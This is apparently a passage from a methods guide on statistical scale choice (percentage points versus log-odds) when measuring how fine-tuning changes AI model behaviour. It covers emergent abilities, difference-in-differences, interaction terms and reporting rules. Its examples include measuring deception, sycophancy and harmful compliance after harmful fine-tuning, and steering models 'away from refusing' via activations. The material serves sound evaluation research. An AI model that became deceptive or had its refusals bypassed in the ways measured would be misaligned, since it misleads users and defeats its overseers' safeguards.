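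They conclude that preferences for politicians passed to the student significantly more strongly than preferences for animals. The ten animals came from the original study. For new categories such as politicians, they asked the models for their favourites and picked two common answers, two middling ones and two rare ones. The rare names probably had very low baselines, which could favour politicians in log-odds. A politician who rose from 0.06% to 5% would gain about twice as much in log-odds as an animal that rose from 10% to 50%, but only 5 percentage points compared with the animal's 40.

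The Trump result is harder to dismiss. Trump's rate rose from 0.06% to 78%, which is a larger effect on any scale than for any animal that started higher and finished lower. Moving from individual names to category averages is more doubtful, because the average effect is larger for politicians on one scale but might be smaller on another, depending on the rates for all 16 names.

The share of valid answers, meaning those that named one animal as requested, also changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, about 99% of the control students' answers to the animal questions were valid, but only about 50% were after training on data from an animal-loving teacher. If such a student named its target animal in 30% of all responses and in none of the invalid ones, the animal would make up 60% of its valid answers, and the log-odds would be 1.25 higher than when counting all responses. Counting all responses could therefore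 understate the effect on which animal the students name.

The same model refused about 20% to 25% of questions about politicians before training and after control training, but less often after training on data from a politician-loving teacher. Even a fall in refusals from 25% to zero would multiply the rate of naming a given politician by at most 1.33, so fewer refusals can explain very little of a rise from 0.06% to 78%.

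Other findings in the study are less sensitive to the scale. One model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect, while Qwen showed a large one. That difference holds on every scale, unless Ministral's effect was too small to measure. Van der Weijden and colleagues also compared number sequences of one, two and three digits, and found that shorter numbers passed on the preference more strongly for every animal except the panda. Each comparison involves the same animal and original model. If the control students' rates were also similar, the changes being compared start from nearly the same rate, and only an unusual scale would alter their order.

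### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A claim that a rising rate suddenly sped up always depends on the measurement scale, because it compares the changes over adjacent intervals. The longest-running dispute of this kind is about how abilities change as models get larger.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 1% of the problems, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%.

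| Measure of the increase | From 6 to 13 billion parameters | From 13 to 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7 | 72 |
| Log-odds | 2.15 | 3.83 |
| Percentage points per doubling in size | 6.3 | 19.2 |
| Log-odds per doubling in size | 1.93 | 1.02 |
| Percentage points per billion parameters | 1.0 | 0.44 |

The second increase is larger in both percentage points and log-odds, but it also covers a much larger change in model size. Per doubling in size, improvement sped up in percentage points but slowed down in log-odds. Per additional parameter, it slowed down on both scales. Whether the improvement looks sudden therefore depends on how size is measured as well as how performance is measured.

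In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *pᴸ*. For answers of five tokens, equal steps in *p* give very unequal steps in accuracy:

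| | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token correct | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Whole answer correct | 3.1% | 16.8% | 59.0% |

Whole-answer accuracy rises by 14 percentage points and then by 42, but in log-odds the two rises are nearly equal, at 1.83 and 1.97. For answers of a fixed length, *pᴸ* is a monotone rescaling of *p*, so choosing between *p* and *pᴸ* is the same problem as choosing between percentage points and log-odds.

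To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as model size increased, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, they found that even the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

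Unlike *pᴸ*, the ranking metric gives a single question the same score of zero whether the correct option is a close second or far behind. Rescaling can't recover that difference, so an analyst needs the model's probabilities.

Berti and colleagues think that Schaeffer and colleagues overstated their case. They point out that a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000 from the correct 9724. They also object that some of the smooth curves are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% looks no larger than one from 1% to 10%. An ordinary axis would show the 90-point rise more clearly, but it would make it hard to see that the smaller models were improving by similar factors.

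### What continuous metrics can settle

The strongest replies show performance staying flat and then rising. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tracks models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and plots their performance against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of random guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The average probability the models gave to the correct answer followed the same pattern.

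If performance really was flat until the loss fell to 2.2, it stays flat however either axis is rescaled. Performance then improved gradually, so the finding is that improvement had a starting point, not that the ability arrived all at once.

The flat stretch also has to reflect a real lack of improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues added more test problems, they found small improvements where earlier studies had seen none. One of Du and colleagues' metrics, the Brier score, also improved before the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to all the options, so lower is better.

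Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement reflected no knowledge of the answers, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a model puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the other three. It gives the correct answer a probability of 25% on average, and its Brier score is 1.02. If it instead puts 25% on every option, the average probability of the correct answer stays the same, but the score improves to 0.75. The Brier score can therefore improve when a model merely becomes less confident. It also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers, so it isn't a rescaling of accuracy.

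Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times from different random starting points. At some sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that could solve problems longer than those in training and one of models that couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model of each size might therefore see either a sudden jump from failure to success or a smooth curve, depending on luck.

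The researchers found something similar after randomly resetting the last layers of a model with 500 million parameters and retraining it 80 times. When 10% of the retraining data consisted of MMLU questions, one cluster of models scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. The models in the first cluster had not learned to answer in the required format. The clusters remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

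Whether models form two clusters can depend on the scale, because a rescaling that shrinks the gap between the clusters could merge them. This is less of a concern here because the clusters appear in both accuracy and loss. The share of models that score above a fixed threshold is even more robust to rescaling. Zhao and colleagues counted the addition models that scored above 20%, and any monotone rescaling of accuracy moves the threshold along with the scores, so the count stays the same.

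Sudden jumps look less common in data from many existing models. Berti and colleagues describe a study of two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569, in which none of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. But averaging over so many models could hide jumps in individual families if they happen at different sizes.

Another approach is to check whether several measures change at the same time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same stage of training in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. An analyst could smooth any one of these curves by rescaling it, but smoothing them all would require a different rescaling for each, and every rescaling would have to compress the same moment in training. That makes a real change more plausible.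 It could still be a change in learning speed, since anything that briefly made the model learn faster would steepen all the curves together.

By 2026, researchers had largely stopped treating jumps as all real or all artefacts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because other researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score where possible, varying the prompts, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump. A continuous score keeps information that a pass mark discards, but it is still only one of many possible scales.

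Looking inside the model doesn't automatically settle the matter either. Barez and colleagues discuss small models that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. These models first memorise their training examples, and much later their accuracy on new problems rises sharply. Researchers who examined one such model found that the mechanism for solving new problems had grown gradually throughout the long period when accuracy hardly changed.

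## Designing and analysing a comparison of training effects

Ministral and Gemma are hard to compare on deception because they started from different baseline rates. Researchers planning an experiment can often avoid this problem by measuring both training effects from the same baseline.

### Controls that start from the same model

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a harmful dataset makes a model more deceptive. The researcher fine-tunes one copy of the model on the harmful data and another on the same amount of harmless data, then tests both on the same prompts. The shared baseline cancels when the two changes are compared, as it did for the two training methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. The researcher therefore doesn't need to measure it. If the harmful copy ends with a higher rate of deception than the control, the harmful data had the larger effect on every scale. The baseline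 also cancels when each prompt's rate is rescaled before averaging, but the two sets of final rates must then meet the dominance condition for the result to hold on every scale.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around comparisons of this kind. It tests whether a forecaster can predict from the training data which fine-tunes will make a model misbehave. They wrote ten datasets that each contain one kind of fault, such as medical answers with invented statistics, and six benign datasets of verified questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. Every dataset has 1,000 examples, and each model's training settings are the same across datasets.

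The faulty and benign answers aren't perfectly matched. GPT-4o wrote the faulty ones and GPT-5.4 wrote the benign ones, often on other subjects, so part of any difference could come from style or subject. Chen and colleagues also made a closer comparison by mixing sycophantic examples into UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, at 10%, 25% or 50% of the data. The control is UltraChat with none added.

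A same-base control settles only some comparisons. In this invented example, two models each have one:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 25% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 5% | 30% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 20% | 50% |

In both models, the harmful data raised the rate more than the benign data did, on any scale. In percentage points, the extra effect of the harmful data is larger in model B (20 against 15), but in log-odds it is larger in model A (1.56 against 0.85). The nesting test fails here, just as it would without the controls.

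The researcher also can't say how much of model A's rise came from the harmful content and how much from fine-tuning of any kind. Benign fine-tuning accounts for 4 of the 19 percentage points, but slightly more than half of the shift in log-odds (1.65 out of 3.21).

### Telling a real shift from ordinary drift

Even benign fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour a little, so Chen and colleagues counted a shift as real only if it met two criteria. They measured 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each. Each question has four possible answers, one of which is misaligned. They sampled 20 answers per question before and after training.

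At the first gate, they apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the questions by how much their rates changed and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls. The result must be significant at the 5% level. With 200 questions, though, an average rise of only half a percentage point can pass. At the second gate, the average rise must therefore also exceed a floor,

floor = *m* + *Ks*,

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rises that the same model showed after the six benign fine-tunes. Chen and colleagues chose *K* separately for each model. They repeatedly calculated the floor from three of the benign fine-tunes and checked it on the other three, then took the smallest *K* that gave a false alarm in at most 5% of cases. Only about 22% of the benchmark's test cases counted as real increases under the full rule.

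The second gate is valuable because it checks whether an innocuous fine-tune would have moved the model as far as this one did. Adding test questions can't replace that check, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how far this fine-tune moved the model.

Both gates still depend on the scale. Rescaling keeps the direction of each question's change but can alter which changes are largest, which can change the result of the signed-rank test. A sign test only counts how many questions rose and how many fell, so it gives the same result on every scale, but it usually needs more data.

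The floor can also depend on the scale. Suppose that the six benign fine-tunes leave the rate at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and the harmful one leaves it at 10%. With *K* = 2, the harmful fine-tune has to leave the rate above 8.4% if the analyst calculates the floor in percentage points, but above 11.0% if the analyst uses log-odds, so it passes only in percentage points.

The harmful fine-tune ends higher than all six benign ones on every scale. This is limited evidence, because the harmful fine-tune would still come first one time in seven if its data were no different from the rest. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 benign fine-tunes. A floor based on the mean and standard deviation needs fewer, but it depends on the choice of scale and on a spread estimated from six runs. When Chen and colleagues left out one of the six, 8 of their 426 test labels changed from "no increase" to "increase".

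### When the evaluator has no same-base control

An outside evaluator often can't fine-tune a copy of the model. Suppose that an evaluator tests two companies' models in spring and again in autumn. Between the two rounds, one company adds new safety training, and the evaluator switches to more persuasive prompts because the old ones have become public. Rates of harmful compliance rise for both models:

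| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Model without new training | 50% | 60% |
| Model with new training | 10% | 17% |

The evaluator can use the untrained model to estimate the effect of the new prompts. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, which here means that both models would have changed by the same amount without the new training.

If the amounts are equal in percentage points, the trained model would have reached 20%, so training lowered its rate by 3 points. If they are equal in log-odds, it would have reached only 14.3%, so training raised its rate by 2.7 points. The direction of the training effect therefore depends on the scale here, which can't happen with a same-base control and a single pooled rate.

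Barkowski's *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences* (2021) gives an example in which the estimated effect is −630 in the original units and +0.25 in logarithms. Barkowski points out that parallel trends can hold on both scales only in special cases, mainly when the two groups start at the same level or the comparison group doesn't change.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2022), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when parallel trends holds under every monotone rescaling of the outcome. For an evaluator with several responses to each prompt, the outcome is the prompt-level rate. The condition is that, without the new training, the share of prompts at or below any given rate would have changed by the same number of percentage points in both models. Their proof, much like that of the dominance condition, uses a rescaling with a jump at one threshold. If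 parallel trends holds both with and without the jump, the share of prompts below the threshold must have changed equally in both models.

They show that this can happen in three situations:

- The two models would have had the same distribution of rates in each round, as if chance had decided which one received the training.
- Without the training, neither model's distribution would have changed between rounds.
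- Some share of the prompts fits the first description, and the rest fit the second.

A same-base control creates the first situation, since the two copies are identical until training begins. An evaluator who keeps the prompts, grader and sampling settings fixed creates the second, and doesn't need a comparison model. If only the grader has changed, the evaluator only needs to regrade the saved responses from spring. If the prompts have changed, the evaluator can run the new ones on the old model, if the company still offers it.

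The mixed situation is harder to defend. Roth and Sant'Anna illustrate it with invented earnings. Half of the workers are young, and their earnings change in the same way in both groups. The other half are older, and their earnings differ between the groups but never change. In both groups, average earnings then rise by 10.47 and average log earnings rise by 0.50. An evaluator would need a reason to think that the prompts divide in a similar way.

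The data can sometimes rule out all three situations. The evaluator takes the trained model's spring distribution and adds the change seen in the comparison model. If the result contains a negative share, parallel trends can't hold on every scale:

| Rate of harmful compliance on a prompt | Comparison model, spring | Comparison model, autumn | Trained model, spring | Implied for the trained model, autumn |
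|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 60% of prompts | 30% | 20% | −10% |
| 10% to 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Above 50% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to US states that raised their minimum wage. With 2007 as the starting year, the implied share of people earning about $5 to $7 an hour was negative, and they rejected the hypothesis that parallel trends hold on every scale (p < 0.001). With 2010 as the starting year, they could not reject it (p = 0.29). They warn that passing the test doesn't prove the assumption.

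The test adds nothing if each response is a separate outcome coded 0 or 1, because replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers multiplies every change by the same factor. It is still useful when an analyst converts pooled rates into log-odds, as the spring and autumn example shows.

An evaluator who can't restore a common starting point has to justify the choice of scale. Barkowski suggests checking earlier rounds of testing for the scale on which the two models moved in parallel. Roth and Sant'Anna are more doubtful, because several scales can fit the earlier rounds and still give different predictions for the next one. Fernández-Val, van Vuuren and colleagues (2026), in *A simple distributional difference-in-differences estimator for univariate and bivariate outcomes*, prefer scales such as log-odds because these never predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. But a prediction within that range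 can still be wrong, so the evaluator in the example should report both estimates and say that the direction is uncertain.

### Comparing doses instead of effects

Researchers can also vary the amount of training and find out how much it takes to reach a chosen rate. In this invented example, two models train on increasing numbers of harmful examples:

| Harmful examples | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
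|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 8% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 10% | 13% | 18% | 25% | 55% |

After 800 examples, neither model's interval from starting to current probability contains the other's, so which model changed more depends on the scale. But model A reached 25% after 200 examples, and model B only after 400. This comparison doesn't depend on the scale, because rescaling moves the 25% target along with the curves. Model A also started further from the target, so a head start can't explain why it got there sooner.

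The models' order can still depend on the target. Model B passes 50% before 800 training examples, while model A only just reaches 50% at that point. Researchers should therefore choose the target in advance or report several.

In the running example, no single target works yet, because compliance on the familiar prompts never fell as low as the new prompts' starting rate. The developer could continue training until compliance on the familiar prompts also fell below, say, 5%. Even then, the new prompts might reach 5% first simply because they started closer to it.

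Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, applied the idea to steering a model's activations. Developers usually choose the strength of steering in ordinary chat, but may then use the model as an agent that works with tools. An earlier study by Pinto had summarised the difference with a gain ratio, the effect of steering on the agent divided by its effect in chat at the same strength. The new study varied the strength in both settings and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. Pinto steered models towards refusing requests ("induce") or away from it ("bypass"), and examined the gain ratio in five cases:

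| Model and steering | Gain ratio, lowest to highest | Midpoint of the curve in chat | Midpoint as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 0.07 to 1.11 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 0.59 to 3.88 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 0.91 to 2.01 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 0.87 to 2.61 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 0.84 to 10.05 | 33.0 | 20.6 |

The gain ratio crossed 1 in all five cases, so steering seemed to affect the agent more at some strengths and the chat model more at others. Two cases with opposite changes could also have nearly equal ratios. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at one strength and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B (induce) at another, yet Llama needed stronger steering as an agent and Qwen needed weaker steering.

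Pinto then refitted the curves with five link functions, which are different formulas for the S-shape. The direction of the shift between chat and agent stayed the same in all 25 combinations, but its size varied by up to a factor of three. A crossing point on a fully measured curve would not depend on the formula. With only about seven strengths measured per curve, the values in between come from the formula, which probably explains some of the variation.

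A shift with a stable direction may still not be well established. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-3B's shift includes zero. Llama is the only model that clearly needed stronger steering as an agent, but its interval also includes zero, barely, when Pinto excludes the strengths at which steering no longer stood out from random vectors.

Another case shows why researchers should look at the measured points as well as the fitted midpoint. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B, acting as an agent, towards refusal, the response rose to almost 100% at a strength of 30 and fell to zero at 43, where nearly all the output was incoherent. The shift was +20.4 when calculated from the fitted curve, but −3.6 when calculated from the points where the measured curves crossed 50%. Pinto excluded the case from the main conclusions.

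### Making doses comparable

Comparing doses avoids the choice of scale for the behaviour rate, but the result still depends on the units of the dose. In Pinto's study, Gemma-3-12B's midpoint was 886 units lower as an agent than in chat, compared with 12 units for Qwen2.5-7B (induce). But Gemma's units are much smaller. Both models reached their midpoints as agents at about 62% of the strength needed in chat, so the shifts are nearly equal when expressed as ratios.

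Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that inconsistent units can help create an apparent scaling law. They steered models towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much more likely related words became. When they used a fixed multiple of the raw steering vector, the effect grew steadily across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the same multiple was a different intervention in each model, because the vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations it was added to, with no clear relation to model size.

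The apparent trend had two other causes besides the raw units. Wu and colleagues had measured the probability of a single word, and they had steered every model at the same relative depth and nominal strength. After they corrected any one of these three choices, the trend was no longer statistically significant. For example, when they kept the raw units and the fixed settings but measured the log-probability of the target concept minus that of a control concept, the effect rose by 0.22 per doubling in model size (95% interval −0.02 to 0.62).

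The main analysis, which applied all three corrections, gave an estimate of 0.31 (interval −0.11 to 0.73). The data therefore don't establish either that larger models are easier to steer or that size makes no difference.

Training doses are also hard to compare. Two sets of a thousand examples may contain different numbers of tokens, and the same learning rate may change one model's weights much more than another's. Comparisons are safest within one model, for instance between two datasets with examples of similar length.

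Researchers also need to decide whether to compare models at equal doses or at the doses they receive. *Quantities of Interest for Interactions* (Serrano-Serrat, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simulation of extreme temperatures and health. In the simulation, richer and poorer people respond identically at any level of exposure, but poorer people are exposed more often, and each additional hot or cold day does more harm when exposure is already high. A general rise in extreme temperatures would therefore hurt poorer people more. Similarly, another 100 harmful examples might affect two models with the same dose curve differently if one had already trained on 800 and the other on none.

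### What a product term in logistic regression measures

Once the data are in, many analysts fit a logistic regression. For the running example, the model is

log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*N* + *b*₃*TN*,

where *T* is 1 after training and 0 before it, and *N* is 1 for new prompts and 0 for familiar ones. The last term is the product term. Its coefficient, *b*₃, is the log-odds shift on the new prompts minus the shift on the familiar ones, which is −1.69 + 1.39 = −0.31 before rounding.

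In percentage points, the interaction is (2 − 10) − (20 − 50) = +22, which has the opposite sign to the coefficient.

Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, made this possibility widely known among economists. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, report that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in logit or probit models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly. They add that exp(*b*₃) is a ratio of two odds ratios, not an odds ratio as many researchers assume. In the running example it is 0.18/0.25 = 0.73.

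Removing the product term doesn't remove the interaction in probability. With *b*₃ = 0, compliance on the new prompts would have fallen to 2.7% instead of 2%, and the interaction would still have been +22.7 points.

The two interactions can also differ in significance. With 500 independent responses behind each of the four rates, *b*₃ has a standard error of 0.38 and is less than one standard error from zero. The 22-point interaction has a standard error of 3.2 points and is almost seven standard errors from zero. An analyst who reported "no significant interaction" from the regression output would be wrong if readers took the result to apply to percentage points as well as log-odds.

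Ai and Norton's critics agree with the algebra but not with the advice to report the interaction in probability. The statistics blog Data Colada calls the part of the interaction that comes from the shape of the S-curve "mechanical" and the part in the product term "conceptual". In one of its examples, the product term is +0.25, but increasing one factor from 1 to 2 reduces the other's effect by 8 percentage points. A school that wants to know whether texting parents will help a student get an A needs probabilities, because the ceiling on grades matters. The blog recommends the product term when a researcher uses grades only as a sign of how involved students are.

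This fits the disagreement in the running example, where one researcher counts harmful responses and the other cares about what underlies them. But the product term isolates a conceptual interaction only if the underlying influences add in log-odds. If compliance requires three successive choices, as in an earlier example, the product term would be negative even though training had a smaller effect on each choice for the new prompts.

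Puhani (2012), in *The treatment effect, the cross difference, and the interaction term*, objected on other grounds. Puhani argued that the treatment effect in a difference-in-differences study is the difference between the treated group's actual outcome and its predicted outcome with the product term set to zero. This difference always has the same sign as the product term's coefficient. In the spring and autumn example, it is 17% minus 14.3%, or +2.7 percentage points, while Ai and Norton's interaction is −3 points.

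Barkowski reconciles the two positions by pointing out that each assumes parallel trends on a different scale. Ai and Norton's interaction is the training effect if the models would have moved in parallel in percentage points, and Puhani's is the effect if they would have moved in parallel in log-odds. The regression fits the four rates perfectly in either case, so we can't use its fit to choose between the two assumptions.

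### Converting a fitted model into percentage points

An analyst can fit a model in log-odds and still report percentage points. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd, in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, distinguish the scale of estimation from the scale of interest. To get from one to the other, the analyst:

1. uses the fitted model to predict each prompt's rate before training and after it,
2. subtracts the first prediction from the second for every prompt,
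3. averages these differences within each set of prompts, and
4. subtracts one set's average from the other's to get the interaction.

The order of the first three steps matters. In the earlier split set, with prompts at log-odds of −4 and +4, the average rise was 2 percentage points. An analyst who averaged the log-odds first would get zero, predict a rise from 50% to 73%, and report 23 points, even though no prompt in the set started near 50%.

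Data Colada cites the econometrician Greene, who considers an average interaction close to meaningless, even in probability, when the individual values differ in sign. For example, interactions of +11 and −8 points average to +1.5, which describes neither. Greene recommends plotting the individual values. For a behaviour rate, the average still gives the net change in the number of responses showing the behaviour, but plotting each prompt's change against its baseline rate would show how the change varies with the baseline.

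Standard errors need converting too. Norton and colleagues use the delta method, which estimates how small errors in the coefficients affect the predicted probabilities. The analyst can instead resample the prompts many times and repeat all four steps on each sample.

The same approach works for difference-in-differences. Wooldridge's *Simple approaches to nonlinear difference-in-differences with panel data* shows how to estimate average effects on the treated group when the parallel trends assumption holds on a transformed scale such as log-odds. His *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections* (2026) covers studies that draw a new sample in each period, as an evaluator does when replacing the test prompts.

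A fitted model is unnecessary when a study has only four pooled rates, because subtracting them directly gives the same interaction. It becomes useful when prompts have different numbers of usable responses, or when there are too few responses to measure each prompt's rate separately.

### Modelling prompts and training runs

Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, and so do responses from the same training run. An analyst who treats them all as independent will usually be too confident. Hierarchical models deal with this by estimating how much prompts and runs vary. A simple version for a training study is

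log-odds = *a* + *a*ⱼ + (*b* + *b*ⱼ + *u*ₛ)*T*.

Here *a* is the average baseline in log-odds, and *a*ⱼ is how far prompt *j* lies above or below it. The average training effect is *b*, and the effect differs from this average by *b*ⱼ for prompt *j* and by *u*ₛ for training run *s*. Researchers often call these runs seeds because each starts from a different random seed.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for Bayesian models of this kind. The models can cover repeated attempts, questions, subject areas and several language models at once. Each question's estimate draws partly on data from similar questions, which is called partial pooling. For example, if a prompt shows the behaviour in 0 of 10 responses, its raw log-odds are minus infinity, but the model estimates a low rate above zero, based partly on the other prompts.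 Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars.

A follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), compared four ways of measuring uncertainty. Ordinary confidence intervals and a bootstrap that resampled individual items ignored the grouping in the data and gave biased estimates of performance, which could make models look different when they weren't. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with less data. Hierarchical models, the fourth method, were less biased on question-and-answer tests and the most stable on an agent benchmark. Their estimates of how much reasoning helped were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as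 those from the group bootstrap.

A stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate, since a strong prior would also keep it from moving. For prompts with rates near zero, partial pooling relies on an assumed distribution of log-odds, usually a bell curve, and the analyst should check whether another distribution changes the result. The coefficient *b* is the shift in log-odds at the prompt level, which is normally larger than the shift in the log-odds of the pooled rate because odds ratios are non-collapsible. The analyst can report both scales from one fit by converting the model's predictions into average percentage-point differences.

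Variation between training runs can matter more than any of these details. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model three times with different seeds, samples 2,000 responses from each run, and finds behaviour rates of 12%, 20% and 31%. Treating all 6,000 responses as independent gives an average of 21% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Treating the three runs as the sample gives a standard error of 5.5 points. Doubling the responses from each run would hardly reduce the 5.5 points, but six runs with 1,000 responses each would reduce it to about 3.9. A study with only one run per dataset, like EMERGE, can't estimate the variation between runs.

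## Rules for reporting training effects

If a study reports its rates and counts, readers can run the nesting test or convert a result to another scale in a couple of minutes. Medical researchers have had guidelines on such reporting for years, with mixed results. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of 52 trial reports in leading journals, found that many compared a treatment's effects in different groups only in relative terms, such as odds ratios. In 79% of the trials, the researchers had registered all these comparisons in advance, so registration alone hadn't solved the problem.

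Eight rules cover most of what a reader of a fine-tuning study needs:

1. Print every rate before and after training, with the counts behind it. Readers can calculate any other measure from these, but they can't recover the rates from a difference or an odds ratio alone.
2. Make clear whether the claim is about the direction of one rate, an average over prompts, or a comparison between two effects. A rise in one pooled rate is a rise on every scale, but an average or a comparison can reverse.
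3. Run the nesting test on a comparison, or check the dominance condition for an average, and state the result. If the claim passes, nobody needs to argue about scales.
4. If the claim is not scale-free, name the scale in the claim itself and explain why it suits the purpose. A scale that appears only in the methods section disappears when other people quote the claim.
5. Give both the percentage-point difference and the log-odds shift, with an interval for each. They can rank two effects in opposite orders, and one can be precise when the other isn't.
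6. Flag every rate near 0% or 100%, and every correction for zero counts or grading errors. Near the bounds, a log-odds shift may depend more on the correction than on the data.
7. State how many responses the model generated, how many the researchers removed for incoherence or refusal, and how many remained. Training can change which responses get through the filter.
8. Choose the main scale before seeing the results, and record the choice publicly. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the researchers chose it for its results.

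Medical guidelines already include several of these rules. CONSORT (2025), a checklist for randomised trials, calls for both absolute and relative effect sizes for binary outcomes, along with the number of participants in each analysis. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, advise readers to ask which scale researchers used to examine an interaction, and why. The EQUATOR Network's *12b. Statistical methods*, which covers observational studies, acknowledges that researchers prefer different scales but says they should make their choice clear.

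### A template from epidemiology

Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, proposed a template table with four steps. ENCePP's *Effect modification and interaction*, part of a European guide for researchers who study the effects of medicines, still refers readers to it. To compare a treatment's effects in two groups, researchers:

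1. compare every combination of treatment and group with a single reference combination,
2. give the treatment's effect within each group,
3. measure the interaction on both an additive and a multiplicative scale, with confidence intervals and p-values, and
4. list the confounders they adjusted for.

The table also shows how many people in each cell had the outcome and how many didn't. A second version, for the joint effect of two factors, adds the effect of the second factor at each level of the first. A study of fine-tuning and a trigger phrase would use the second version, because the researcher controls both. The first version fits the running example, because a researcher can't make a familiar request new.

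Researchers need to adapt the template for fine-tuning studies. The single reference combination is most useful when they can't measure risks directly, as in a case-control study. In a fine-tuning study, they can report the actual rates.

A report should replace its list of confounders with a list of everything that affects the measurement, such as the grader, its cut-offs, the sampling temperature and the amount of training. These details can matter as much as the training. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same model outputs with different graders and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. That is a difference of 1.35 in log-odds, almost as large as the effect of training on the familiar prompts in the running example.

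Here is the adapted template for the running example, with 400 independent responses behind each rate and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Prompts | Harmful before | Harmful after | Percentage-point difference | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 200 of 400 (50%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | −30.0 (−36.3 to −23.7) | −1.39 (−1.70 to −1.07) |
| New | 40 of 400 (10%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | −8.0 (−11.2 to −4.8) | −1.69 (−2.47 to −0.92) |
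| Interaction (new minus familiar) | | | +22.0 (14.9 to 29.1) | −0.31 (−1.14 to 0.53) |

As in the earlier regression, the interaction is positive in percentage points and negative in log-odds, and only the percentage-point interaction is clearly different from zero. A reader who saw only the percentage points would conclude that the training generalised weakly, even though the two sets do not clearly differ in log-odds.

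More than two thirds of the variance in the log-odds interaction comes from the cell with only eight harmful responses. More data would narrow the interval, but if the rates stayed the same, the interaction would still have opposite signs in probability and log-odds. With 3,000 responses in each cell, both intervals would exclude zero.

Below the table, the developer should state that the comparison fails the nesting test. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the failure. Compliance was higher on the familiar prompts by 40 points before training (90% interval 35.2 to 44.8) and by 18 points afterwards (14.5 to 21.5).

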